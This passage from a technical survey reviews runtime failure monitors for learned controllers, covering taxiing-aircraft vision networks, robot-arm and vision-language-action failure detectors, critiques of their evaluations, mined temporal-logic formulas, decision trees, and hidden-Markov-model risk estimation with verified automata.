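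*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), an earlier version of this work, defined an anomalous image by its consequences for the aircraft, so nobody has to decide whether an image looks strange.

One monitor is an image classifier trained on 240,000 images from three runways in the morning and at night, and tested on evening images from those runways and two new ones. With a threshold of 0.5, it detected 98.0% of the dangerous images and classified 94.3% of all images correctly. Lowering the threshold to 0.019 raised the detection rate to 99.2% but reduced overall accuracy to 89.8%. Performance varied widely within the test set. At San Francisco, one of the new runways, the monitor with the lower threshold detected 99.9% of the dangerous images under a clear sky, but it raised false alarms on more than a quarter of all images there.

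Many of the remaining errors involved states near the edge of the tube, where almost identical images have opposite labels. The monitor also did badly on a test runway with yellow lines. These lines caused errors in the steering network, and no runway in the monitor's training data had yellow lines.

As a fallback, the aircraft slowed by 0.01 metres per second each time the monitor flagged an image. This reduced the share of starting states from which the aircraft left the runway from 25.75% to 14.83%. Some of the remaining failures may be due to the fallback braking too slowly. At 25 images a second, the aircraft would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop, even if the monitor flagged every image.

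### Measuring unfamiliarity

A novelty detector has no labels to predict, so its designers have to choose a measure of how unusual an input is. An early choice was reconstruction error, the difference between an image and an autoencoder's copy of it. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. After training on normal images, it rebuilds similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar input. SelfOracle applied reconstruction error to simulated self-driving cars in 2020.

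Newer detectors mostly work with embeddings. Kapoor and colleagues measured the distance to a few reference images that define a concept, whereas a novelty detector measures the distance to the training data as a whole. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. If the training embeddings have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the squared distance of a new embedding $z$ is

$$(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

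The matrix accounts for how much each number normally varies. Suppose two independent numbers have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A deviation of 1 in the first number adds 0.25 to the squared distance, and a deviation of 1 in the second adds 100.

A density model estimates how probable an observation is under the training data. One type learns to transform training observations into random noise with a bell-curve distribution. A new observation that lands far from the centre of the curve is probably unfamiliar. Random network distillation trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is accurate only on inputs like those in the training data, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar input without any need to estimate probabilities.

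A monitor can also use the controller's own uncertainty. Engineers can train several copies of a network from different random starting weights and measure how much their outputs disagree. If a controller chooses its actions partly at random, they can also sample several plans for the same moment and measure how much the plans differ.

### Detectors for robot arms

Most recent work on learned monitors concerns robot arms, which can fail often without hurting anyone. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, a novelty detector that learns only from successful runs. Its alarm threshold varies during a task, so a score that is normal while the gripper closes may trigger an alarm later.

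The team compared nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. The best score in each setting had a mean balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. A detector could reach 76% by catching 76% of failures with false alarms in 24% of successful runs, or by catching 90% with false alarms in 38%. Choosing the best score after the test makes the figures optimistic, though the density score based on noise performed best most often. That score took about 0.04 seconds per step to compute, against 1.45 seconds for a rival method that draws 256 plans each time.

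SAFE is a hazard predictor for vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), the numbers in such a model's last layer fall into a common "failure zone" when a run goes wrong, even if the tasks differ. One version of SAFE feeds these numbers, $e_\tau$, to a small network $g$ and adds up the results:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} \sigma(g(e_\tau)),$$

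where $\sigma$ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the sum up in failed runs and down in successful ones.

The evaluation used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 50%. On simulated tasks absent from the training data, SAFE averaged 78.0%, and the best distance-based score reached 73.9%. The distance-based scores also used failed runs, subtracting the distance to past failures from the distance to past successes. The gap therefore shows only that a small trained network used the same data somewhat better, and doesn't measure how much failure data help.

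SAFE's training labels every moment of a failed run "failure", including the moments before anything went wrong. *FailureSpot* (2026) argues that this makes alarms come too early or too late, and reports better detection on three robot models when training targets individual moments. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds runs with altered images and instructions to the training and calibration data, which made detection more reliable than SAFE's when the surroundings or the wording of the instructions changed.

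An alarm from SAFE is a single number with no explanation. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard predictor called MIND that also indicates what went wrong. MIND splits the robot model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature gets a name such as "gripper near the bowl" only if that description is true almost every time the feature is active, and this also holds on new runs. The alarm score is a weighted sum of how long each named feature has been active and how often it has switched on and off, so engineers can calculate exactly how much each feature contributed. If the gripper closes short of a bowl while "gripper closing next" is active and "gripper near the bowl" is not, the robot is more likely to have closed the gripper too early than to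 have misjudged the bowl's position.

On all three robot models tested, the named features detected failures as well as the full, unsplit activity did, so the explanations did not reduce accuracy. On one model, the named features had a ROC-AUC of 99.1%, compared with 98.8% for the full activity, and produced half as many false alarms.

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on the consequences of an alarm. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) considers simulated robots that stop and start over after every alarm. Under its cost model, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would do more harm than good if its false-alarm rate exceeded a threshold of 2.0 to 3.3%, depending on the robot model and tasks.

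*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) needs no data from failed runs. It combines the Mahalanobis distance in the robot model's last layer with a check on whether the robot's consecutive plans agree. The robot plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. If they keep differing where they overlap, something is probably wrong. An occasional change of plan is normal, so the detector averages the difference over time, giving the newest value a weight of 10%. After a sudden, lasting jump, the average takes seven new plans to move more than halfway to the new level. The distance score needs no such averaging, so it can react sooner.

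Either signal can set off the alarm. On a real task with cups, the combined detector scored 0.93 with one robot model and 0.63 with another, where 1 means perfect precision at every level of recall. Its performance can therefore vary widely with the controller it monitors.

### A clock as a failure detector

Many of these test results are flawed because a run typically stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. If successful runs take at most 20 seconds and failed ones last 48, a timer that raises an alarm at 24 seconds will detect every failure with no false alarms, using no data from the robot.

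Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, calibrated and tested such a clock in the same way as FIPER, a 2025 detector that combines the novelty of the camera images with the spread of the robot's planned actions. The clock equalled or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of five tasks. On a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, the clock scored 0.971 and FIPER 0.712. To confirm the cause, the team collected 816 new runs with another robot model and changed only the rule for when a run ends. The clock scored 0.500, no better than guessing, when all runs had the same length, and 0.965 when successful runs stopped early.

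A fairer test considers only runs still going at a given moment, because the clock classifies all of them the same way. A quarter of the way to the time limit, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.533 on the block-pushing task and between 0.547 and 0.669 on three others. FIPER's output therefore carried some information beyond elapsed time, but much less than its headline scores suggested. On a measure that gives more credit for early alarms, the clock never clearly outperformed FIPER.

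Li and colleagues did not rerun SAFE's trained detectors. SAFE's evaluation cuts all runs of a task to the length of the shortest, which removes the advantage of using elapsed time to predict failure within that task. Pooling the tasks creates another problem, because some are much harder than others. On 500 of SAFE's published runs, a score based only on how often each task fails reached a ROC-AUC of 84.3%. This score can't be computed for a task nobody has tried, but it shows that a detector can reach a high pooled ROC-AUC by recognising hard tasks rather than failing runs.

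The same team also measured how much camera images improve a detector that already has the robot's position and commands. In 1,248 new runs of two tasks, the images raised ROC-AUC by 0.35 percentage points, below the 2 points the team had set as the threshold for a useful gain. The commands may already contain some visual information, since the controller uses the camera. Still, the result fits Xu and colleagues' observation that their scores sometimes depended more on whether the gripper was open than on anything in the images.

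### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous ones

A novelty detector is useful as a safety monitor only if unfamiliar inputs tend to be dangerous and familiar ones tend to be safe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs involve unfamiliar inputs and 40 of those fail, while 45 of the other 900 fail. Even a perfect novelty detector, which flags exactly the 100 unfamiliar runs, would miss 45 of the 85 failures and raise 60 false alarms.

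In the towel experiments, unfamiliar inputs were sometimes harmless. Xu and colleagues gave the robot a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, or a green towel when it had only seen white and grey ones. It usually failed but sometimes succeeded. With thresholds from the familiar setting, most detectors got worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. The team argues that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. That is reasonable if the requirement includes smooth movement, but if the towel only has to end up folded, these were false alarms. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting helps, but someone must first notice that the setting is new and collect the runs.

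*SAFE* objects more broadly to treating novelty as danger. People give general-purpose robots new tasks all the time, and current models succeed at 30 to 60% of them, compared with 80 to 90% of familiar ones. Novelty is therefore evidence of danger, but a detector that raised an alarm on all new tasks would be wrong on 30 to 60% of them.

The taxiing aircraft is the opposite case. On a clear morning, the steering network mistook a well-lit marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night, from the same starting position, the marking was too dark to cause this error and the aircraft stayed on the runway. Chakraborty and colleagues also trained five versions of the network and treated disagreement among them as a warning. However, all five confidently agreed on a wrong estimate in some dangerous states, and they disagreed in some harmless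 states near the middle of the runway.

Guérin and colleagues argued in 2023 that detecting novelty is not the same as detecting a network's errors. The taxiing experiment goes further, showing that even the network's true error was a poor guide to danger. The aircraft recovered from large errors when it started from some positions, while from others small errors accumulated until it left the runway. A monitor given the exact error in each estimate would still have raised false alarms and missed failures. The evidence consists of maps of dangerous states in a simulator, without overall error rates, but it refutes the assumption that a monitor need only find the inputs on which the network is wrong.

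Defenders of novelty detection reply that failure data are scarce. Xu and colleagues point out that a robot putting a square on a peg can drop it early or late, tilt it in several directions or never pick it up, and that a classifier trained on some of these failures may not recognise the rest. One earlier project they cite needed about 2,000 robot runs to train a failure classifier. Failures also become rarer as controllers improve. *SAFE* had to leave out one task, picking up a Coke can, because the robot succeeded 98% of the time.

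The example of the yellow runway lines supports the defenders, because a hazard predictor had trouble with a danger that was missing from its training data. SAFE's results on new tasks are evidence against the defenders, because they suggest that some signs of failure carry over between tasks. Failure data are also scarcer for some systems than for others. A robot arm can drop a bowl 30 times in an afternoon, but engineers can't let aircraft leave the runway to collect examples, so they have to simulate these failures, and the quality of the data depends on the simulator. Scarcity is a reason to train a detector without failures, but engineers still need some failures to estimate how many it misses, though fewer than they would need for training.

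An engineer can also use both kinds of monitor for different purposes. The hazard predictor triggers the fallback controller, and the novelty detector signals when an input is outside the hazard predictor's training data, so that its predictions should be trusted less. Credibility has a similar role in neural predictive monitoring. On the runway with yellow lines, a novelty detector might have made the aircraft slow down or request help even while the hazard predictor indicated no danger.

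## Learning a formula or a risk model instead of a black box

A neural hazard predictor turns sensor readings into a score, and an engineer who wants to know what sets off its alarm has to experiment with it. Other learning methods produce monitors that are easier to inspect. Specification mining searches for a temporal-logic formula that most safe runs satisfy and most unsafe runs violate. Another method learns a probabilistic model of the system and uses it to calculate the risk of a violation. These monitors also need training runs, but people can read a formula, and a program can check some model-based monitors on every possible sequence of readings up to a fixed length.

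### From labelled runs to a formula

In the simplest case, a person writes the formula and only a number in it is learned from data. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, does this for a simulated aircraft that a neural network steers along a runway. The rule limits the aircraft's distance from the centreline. To choose the limit, the researchers used a statistical tool that simulated runs from many starting positions and headings, mostly near the boundary between success and failure. With a limit of 30 feet almost every run broke the rule, and with 40 feet about half did. A higher limit lets more runs pass, but also lets the aircraft get closer to the edge of the runway before the alarm. Engineers can fit thresholds for insulin-pump monitors to recorded data in a similar way.

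Fitted numbers are of little use if the formula has the wrong structure. The team intended another rule to raise an alarm when a large heading error $h$ lasts for about ten seconds:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(|h| > 10^\circ \;\mathbf{U}_{[0,9]}\; |h| \le 8^\circ\big).$$

An error of 9 degrees satisfies neither side of the "until", so even a brief error of that size violates the printed formula. The formula $\mathbf{G}(|h| > 10^\circ \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,9]}\,|h| \le 8^\circ)$ matches the description better.

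Nesterini and colleagues learn both the structure of an STL formula and its numerical parameters. They start from a requirement on system-level variables, such as the true distance to the car ahead. A simulator records these variables together with the observable ones, and the method labels each run safe or unsafe by checking the system-level variables against the requirement. It then removes the last $h$ steps of the observable data and searches for a formula that predicts the label from the rest.

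To score a candidate formula $\psi$, the method adds up a cost for the safe runs that violate it (false alarms) and a cost for the unsafe runs that satisfy it (missed detections). If $Y$ is one of these sets of errors and $n$ is the number of training runs with the same true label, the cost is

$$\frac{|Y|}{n} \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}|\rho(\psi,y)| \;+\; 2\cdot\mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{|Y|}{n} > 0.7\right],$$

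where $\rho$ is the robustness and the last factor is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the error rate within the class. The second makes an error more expensive if the formula was wrong by a wide margin. The third heavily penalises a formula that gets more than 70% of a class wrong.

The third term matters because failures are rare. Suppose 30 of 200 runs are unsafe. A formula that is true of every run misclassifies only 15% of them, but it misses every unsafe run, so its loss is at least 1 + 2 = 3. Another formula raises false alarms on 34 of the 170 safe runs and misses 3 of the 30 unsafe ones, so it misclassifies 18.5% of the runs. But if its wrong verdicts have an average margin of 0.1, its loss is only 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.4.

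In this example, each missed detection adds 1/30 to the error rates and each false alarm adds 1/170, so a missed detection counts almost six times as much. That ratio depends on how rare failures are in the training data and doesn't account for how bad a crash would be. The general method lets engineers choose a separate penalty for each kind of error, but the experiments used the same formula for both.

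### Searching the grammar

An engineer first chooses a grammar, which fixes the predicates and operators a formula may contain. The experiments used STL without "until", with at most seven operators and predicates per formula. Trying every formula would take too long, so the method uses simulated annealing, a random search that becomes more selective over time.

The search begins with a random template such as $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\mathbf{G}(n < c)$, and a standard optimiser finds values for $a$, $b$ and $c$ that give a low loss. The search then replaces a random part of the template with a new one and fits the numbers again. It always keeps a change that lowers the loss. If the loss rises by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. A change that raises the loss by 0.2 has an 82% chance of being kept at $T = 1$ and a 14% chance at $T =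 0.1$. The temperature falls during the search, so the search can escape a poor formula early on and makes mostly small improvements later. It stops after 50 changes, or sooner if the loss falls to 0.05.

Because the search is random, Nesterini and colleagues repeat it ten times on separate batches of 200 runs and combine the ten resulting formulas. Their main method adds up the formulas' robustness values and predicts a safe run if the sum is positive, whereas a majority vote would count each formula equally. If three formulas have robustness 0.02, 0.03 and −0.4, the majority verdict is "safe", but the sum is −0.35, so the monitor raises an alarm. A second version uses the verdict of the formula whose robustness is largest in absolute value. The team scaled every variable to the range from 0 to 1 beforehand, so the choice of units doesn't affect the result.

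### Tests on car-following and traffic cones

The team tested the method on two simulated driving tasks, with 2,000 training runs and 400 test runs per task. In the first task, a car uses a camera to follow a black car through intersections and must stay between 5 and 15 metres behind it. A dark box beside the road can confuse the camera system, and the car may then steer into it. In the second task, the car approaches three traffic cones in front of a broken-down vehicle and must change lanes without touching them. The monitors gave verdicts 100 simulation steps before the end of each run.

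| Method | Car-following: accuracy | Car-following: F1 | Traffic cones: accuracy | Traffic cones: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten mined formulas, sum of robustness | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Ten mined formulas, largest robustness | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Ensemble of decision trees | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Decision tree of STL formulas | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Enumeration of STL formulas | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.07 |

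In the car-following task, 69 of the 400 test runs were unsafe, and the mined formulas detected 53 of them on average. Their precision of 0.95 implies about three false alarms in the 331 safe runs. The decision-tree ensemble labelled every run safe and still had an accuracy of 0.83, because 83% of the runs were safe.

The monitors mined for the traffic cones varied widely in quality, although their F1 averaged 0.83 over ten repetitions of the mining. An average accuracy of 0.93 means about 28 wrong verdicts in 400, and an average recall of 0.96 means that only about one of them was a missed detection. The other 27 or so were false alarms, on about 7% of the safe runs. If every repetition had produced that many, precision would have been about 0.46, but it averaged 0.81. Some repetitions must therefore have produced nearly perfect monitors and others many false alarms. An engineer who mines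 formulas for a real car should test them on new runs before choosing a set.

The comparison also puts the older methods at a disadvantage. They need runs of equal length, so the team cut each run into overlapping windows, labelled every window separately and counted a run as unsafe if the monitor flagged any of its windows. The windows were 15 steps long for the decision-tree ensemble and 300 or 1,500 for the other two. An average car-following run of 1,748 steps yields 1,734 windows of 15 steps. If the car breaks the requirement only near the end, nearly all of these windows are safe, and a method that minimises the number of errors does well by never raising an alarm. The enumeration method also had to learn from batches of 50 runs instead of 200. The experiment is good evidence for a cost function that accounts for rare failures, but weak evidence that formulas are better than trees,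 because a tree trained with a heavier penalty for missed detections might have done much better.

### What the mined formulas check

One of the formulas from the car-following task is

$$\mathbf{F}_{[321,\infty)}\,\mathbf{G}\,(b < 37.6),$$

where $b$ is the number of black pixels in the camera image. Nesterini and colleagues interpret it as a rule that after 321 steps the image must contain fewer than 38 black pixels, so the car should not get too close to a black object. For the traffic cones, after simplification, they give $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,(s \ge 373.9)$, where $s$ is the size of the second-largest box that the object detector draws. Their explanation is that shortly before a crash, the detector has not yet recognised all three cones, so the second box is small or missing.

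On a finite trace, "from some point on, always" holds exactly when the condition holds at the last reading, because that reading can serve as the point. "Always, eventually" also depends only on the last reading. Once the run is long enough, each formula just compares one number from the latest image with a threshold. The formulas are easy to read and take little compute to evaluate, but the temporal operators add almost nothing in these two examples.

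The formulas also show a problem that can't be seen in the scores. In the tests, each monitor gave one verdict per run, at a moment chosen by counting back from the end. On the road, nobody knows when the run will end, so the monitor must give a verdict at every step. While the cones are still far away, the second-largest box is presumably small in every run, so the formula would raise an alarm on safe approaches too. The published false-alarm rates don't cover this case. Crash runs also stop at the crash, so their length alone may be enough to predict the outcome, as it was for the robot arms. The team didn't test a baseline that uses only elapsed time.

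F1 stayed about as high when the monitors gave their verdicts 150 steps before the end instead of 100. At 50 steps, the traffic-cone monitor made no errors, but the team suspects that this would leave too little time to avoid the crash. The tests did not include a fallback controller, so they don't establish whether 100 steps are enough.

Mining ten formulas took 16 hours for car-following and 1.3 hours for the traffic cones, compared with 58 minutes and 8 minutes for the decision-tree ensemble. The extra time is needed only during design. The formulas are far smaller than the trees, which had 100 to 200 nodes in the car-following task. However, the verdict comes from a vote of all ten formulas, and someone who has read only one can't tell how the other nine will vote. The team judged readability themselves. A test with other readers would be worthwhile, because Siu and colleagues' volunteers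 did poorly when they checked STL specifications by eye.

A formula can also be learned by gradient descent instead of random search. This technique, also used to train neural networks, can adjust both the formula's structure and its numbers. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on such a method with a classifier that can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "could be either". Its margin is the smallest absolute robustness among correctly classified runs, and it treats new runs inside that margin as uncertain. The result depends only on how a run's robustness compares with the margin, so multiplying all robustness values by the same factor changes nothing. On benchmark data, the method made fewer errors than earlier ones and gave fewer uncertain answers.

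### Decision trees for operating conditions

A decision tree classifies a case using a series of questions, such as "Is it after noon?" and "Is the sky clear?". In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) trained such trees to recognise the conditions under which a neural network can be trusted. The network was TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline. The trees used the time of day, the weather, the aircraft's starting position and, later, skid marks on the runway. They did not use the images or the network's output, because the reliability of both was in doubt.

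The training data came from 500 simulated runs. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. The team labelled each moment "safe" if the requirement held in at least eight of the ten steps that followed the next five. Skipping five steps gave the monitor time to act, and the eight-step threshold meant that brief deviations did not count.

The first tree raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, when the aircraft's own shadow fell into the camera's view and caused the network to make errors. Under heavy cloud there was no shadow, and the tree raised far fewer alarms. In earlier work, retraining the network on images containing the shadow had removed the problem. A readable monitor can therefore help engineers fix the controller as well as keep it safe.

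Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markings 1,000 feet from its start, where long skid marks covered the centreline. The team added skid marks and a memory of ten steps to the tree's inputs. The new tree raised an alarm after ten steps on skid marks, and a stand-in for a human pilot steered the aircraft back to the centre. The first tree had missed this danger because none of its inputs indicated skid marks, so more training runs with the same inputs would not have helped.

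A tree based on such broad conditions can't distinguish a safe run on a clear afternoon from an unsafe one. If two runs have the same inputs but different outcomes, the engineer can label both unsafe or average their margins. Torfah and colleagues weighted the training in favour of false alarms, which reduced missed departures from the runway, but they report no error rates. They also considered learning an exact automaton instead of an approximate tree, but even with coarse categories, their inputs have 16 × 6 × 4 × 8 × 2 = 6,144 possible combinations at each step, too many for the usual algorithms.

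Torfah and others extended the trees in 2022 and 2023. Nesterini and colleagues report that the extended trees had hundreds of nodes, and that the later work includes a proof that majority voting can make the error rate fall exponentially with the number of trees. Voting doesn't help when all the trees make the same mistake, as they did in the car-following test.

### Estimating a state the monitor cannot observe

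Formulas and trees map readings directly to a verdict, while a hidden Markov model describes the process that generates the readings. It has a finite set of states that the monitor can't observe, a probability $P(s,s')$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ in one step, and a probability $O(s,z)$ that the sensor reading is $z$ in state $s$.

The monitor keeps a belief $b_t(s)$, the probability that the system is in state $s$ given all readings so far. Filtering is the rule for updating it after a new reading $z$:

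$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{O(s',z)\,\sum_{s} b_t(s)\,P(s,s')}{\sum_{u} O(u,z)\,\sum_{s} b_t(s)\,P(s,u)}.$$

The inner sum predicts where the system has moved, the factor $O$ gives more weight to states where the reading is likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the car ahead is braking. A sensor reports "closing" 80% of the time if it is braking and 20% of the time if it isn't. After one report of "closing", the probability of braking is

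$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31.$$

If the state does not change, a second report of "closing" raises the probability of braking to 64%. A contrary report would bring it back to 31%. Because braking is rare, a monitor that raised an alarm at the first "closing" would be wrong about seven times in ten, even though the sensor is right 80% of the time.

The model also accounts for changes of state. If a braking car has a 70% probability of braking for another step, and a car that isn't braking has a 10% probability of starting, the probability that the car is braking falls between the two reports from 31% to 0.31 × 0.7 + 0.69 × 0.1 ≈ 28%. The second report then raises it to 61% instead of 64%.

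The monitor calculates the risk by multiplying the probability of each state by the chance of a violation from that state and adding the results. If braking leads to a violation within the prediction horizon half the time, and not braking does 2% of the time, the risk is 0.61 × 0.5 + 0.39 × 0.02 ≈ 31%. An engineer who considers a missed detection four times as bad as a false alarm would set the threshold at 1/(1 + 4) = 20%, so the monitor raises an alarm because the risk is above the threshold.

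*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) applies this calculation to an aircraft about to land on a runway that a maintenance vehicle may be crossing. The aircraft's sensor reports the vehicle on the right, in the middle or on the left. After the reports "right" and "middle", the probability that the vehicle is in the middle is 9/13, or 69%. After a third report, "left", it falls to about 0.01%. The third report changes the probability so much because the sensor is far more accurate when the aircraft is close.

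### Choices without known probabilities

A hidden Markov model needs a probability for everything, including what the vehicle's driver decides to do, while a Markov decision process can leave the driver's choices open. The monitor can calculate a risk for each way the driver might choose, and Junges and colleagues use the highest risk that fits the readings. This avoids guessing how drivers behave, but it produces false alarms if real drivers rarely make the most dangerous choice.

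Filtering becomes much harder because every combination of choices leads to a different belief, and the monitor has to track all those that might matter. The team constructed a family of models with $2n + 1$ states in which there are $2^n$ such beliefs, or more than a million for 41 states. Dropping small probabilities to save memory isn't safe. In one example, rounding a probability of 1/4 down to zero makes the next reading seem impossible, and the monitor can no longer calculate a risk.

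Their alternative to tracking beliefs copies the model once for each reading received so far and sends any path that contradicts a reading back to the start. Only paths that agree with all the readings reach the end, so the highest probability of ending in a violation is the risk the monitor needs. Standard software can calculate this risk in polynomial time, but the memory required grows with the length of the run.

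The team gave each method one second per reading. On a landing model with about 20,900 states, filtering took 0.01 seconds after 100 readings. On a version with a more complicated sensor, filtering ran out of time in all 50 runs, while the new method needed 0.09 seconds on average. Filtering was competitive when the open choices had little effect on the belief. The team measured speed but not how many false alarms the worst-case assumption causes.

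### Overestimating the risk on purpose

Engineers rarely know the probabilities in a hidden Markov model, so they have to estimate them from runs. If a simulator visits some state five times and the car ahead never brakes in the next step, simple counting gives braking a probability of zero, and the monitor treats a possible danger as impossible.

Skurka and colleagues replace each probability with an interval. Their monitor considers every hidden Markov model whose probabilities lie within the intervals and outputs the highest risk any of them gives. In the braking example, suppose the chance that a car starts braking is between 5% and 25%. After two reports of "closing", the probability of braking is then between 57% and 72%, and the monitor outputs 72%. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the monitor's output is never lower than the risk computed from the true probabilities.

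The intervals start almost as wide as possible and narrow as data arrive. If a state occurs $N$ times and a particular transition follows $k$ times, each end $I$ of the interval moves to

$$\frac{n I + k}{n + N},$$

where $n$ is the weight given to earlier evidence. Take an interval from 5% to 95% with $n = 10$. After 100 visits, 10 of them followed by braking, it shrinks to between 9.5% and 17.7%. After five visits without braking, it still runs from about 3% to 63%, so the monitor remains cautious where data are scarce. When new data contradict the interval, the method gives the earlier evidence less weight.

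Lowering the alarm threshold of an ordinary model would also reduce missed detections, but it would add false alarms everywhere, whereas intervals raise the estimated risk mainly in rarely visited parts of the system. To narrow the intervals efficiently, the team calculates the lowest and highest possible risk for a set of test sequences and simulates more runs where the two are far apart. In one robot test, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two-thirds as many states, but in a small landing model it made little difference.

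The tests used simulated landings, two robots that must not collide, and the board game Snakes and Ladders, with up to 500 test sequences each. At every alarm threshold, the interval monitors missed fewer dangerous sequences than the ideal monitor, except in a version of Snakes and Ladders with some state variables removed. Their false-alarm rates stayed close to the ideal monitor's. An ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk for almost half the sequences in one robot test, usually by a small amount. In a test model built to contain rare dangers, the hidden Markov model sometimes gave a low estimate when the risk was high.

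Two methods that learned without a model did worse. A simple regression failed to reproduce the ideal monitor's error rates as the threshold changed. The neural predictive monitoring of Cairoli and colleagues was much less accurate than the regression, which Skurka and colleagues attribute to its design for deterministic systems. The comparison also favours the interval models because their learner received the states and possible transitions in advance, and the test systems were themselves hidden Markov models. To use these models for a car in traffic, someone would first have to decide what the states are.

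Model size is another obstacle. On a landing model with 10,760 states, every method produced risk estimates far from the ideal ones, and a run on a model twice as large did not finish within 12 hours. In one of the robot tests, the interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for an ordinary hidden Markov model and 0.003 for regression. The interval monitor is still fast enough for a controller that acts 20 times a second.

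The guarantee of caution also depends on a condition that finite data can't ensure. The intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of runs grows without limit, but the method gives no probability that an interval contains the true value after, say, 1,000 runs.

### Automata checked against the model

*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) turns the model into a finite automaton beforehand, so the monitor does not have to calculate probabilities while the car is driving. The paper also proves that the automaton raises its alarms at the right times.

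Their example is a car on a winter road. The car can be on a dry stretch, on an icy stretch or off the road, and the sensor reports "icy" both when the car is on ice and when it is off the road. From a dry stretch, the car moves to ice with probability 90% and slides off the road with probability 10%. From ice, it returns to a dry stretch with probability 50%, stays on ice with probability 25% and slides off the road with probability 25%. A car that has left the road stays off it.

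After the readings "dry, icy", the chance that the car is off the road is 10%. After "dry, icy, icy", the car is either still on ice (0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225), slid off at the second step (0.1), or slid off at the third (0.225). The chance that it is off the road is therefore 0.325/0.55, or 59%. If the alarm threshold is 25%, an automaton that raises an alarm after two "icy" readings in a row is correct for all sequences of up to three readings, without calculating probabilities while the car is driving.

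For larger models, an algorithm called L* learns the automaton. It first uses filtering to check whether particular sequences should raise an alarm, then builds an automaton that fits the results. A verifier searches for a sequence with a risk above the threshold but no alarm, or the reverse. If the verifier finds one, L* uses it to correct the automaton, and the verifier checks the new version.

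There may be more than a billion sequences of readings, too many for the verifier to test one at a time. Instead, it treats the choice of the next reading as a decision, sends paths that contradict the chosen reading back to the start, and uses a synthesis program to look for a sequence that the automaton gets wrong. If none exists, the proof is complete. The problem is coNP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

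Verification time varied widely. For a model of a robot that must recharge its battery, the verifier took 6 seconds to rule out missed detections across about $10^{22}$ sequences of up to ten readings. For a landing model and an automaton with 394 states, the same check took 21 minutes. The winter-road model has only three states, but extending the sequences from 10 readings to 25 raised the time for one check from under a second to 21 minutes. At 20 readings per second, 25 readings cover just over a second of driving, and the proof doesn't apply to longer sequences.

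Van der Maas and Junges also trained automata with random tests in place of the verifier, using up to 100,000 sampled sequences for each check. In 6 of 38 benchmarks, the resulting automaton missed sequences with a risk above the threshold. Random tests can overlook a dangerous sequence that rarely occurs. They also tried accepting either verdict when the risk was close to the threshold, which made the automata two to five times smaller.

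A verified automaton is proven to raise an alarm exactly when the calculated risk is above the threshold, but it still raises false alarms and misses dangers. In the winter example, it raises an alarm after the readings "dry, icy, icy", when 41% of cars are still on the road. It raises no alarm after "dry, icy", when 10% of cars have already left the road. No monitor with the same readings could tell which cars have left the road and which are still on it.

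### When the model is wrong

The proof also assumes that the model is right. If the model is wrong, the proof remains mathematically correct, but the verified automaton's alarms can be wrong. If 30% of cars actually slide off at the first icy stretch, the risk after "dry, icy" is above the threshold of 25%, but the automaton raises no alarm. If the car has winter tyres and slides off only 1% of the time from a dry stretch and 2% from ice, the risk after "dry, icy, icy" is about 6%, and the alarm comes far too early.

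Filtering is just as sensitive to errors in the sensor model. If rain makes the braking sensor report "closing" 40% of the time when the car ahead isn't braking, instead of 20%, two such reports justify a probability of only 31%, but the monitor still calculates 64%. The formula also treats the errors of successive readings as independent. If low sun causes one false report of "closing", it will probably cause the next one too, and the monitor counts the same mistake twice. With 20 images a second, the calculated probability of danger could rise to almost 100% in less than half a second when there is no danger.

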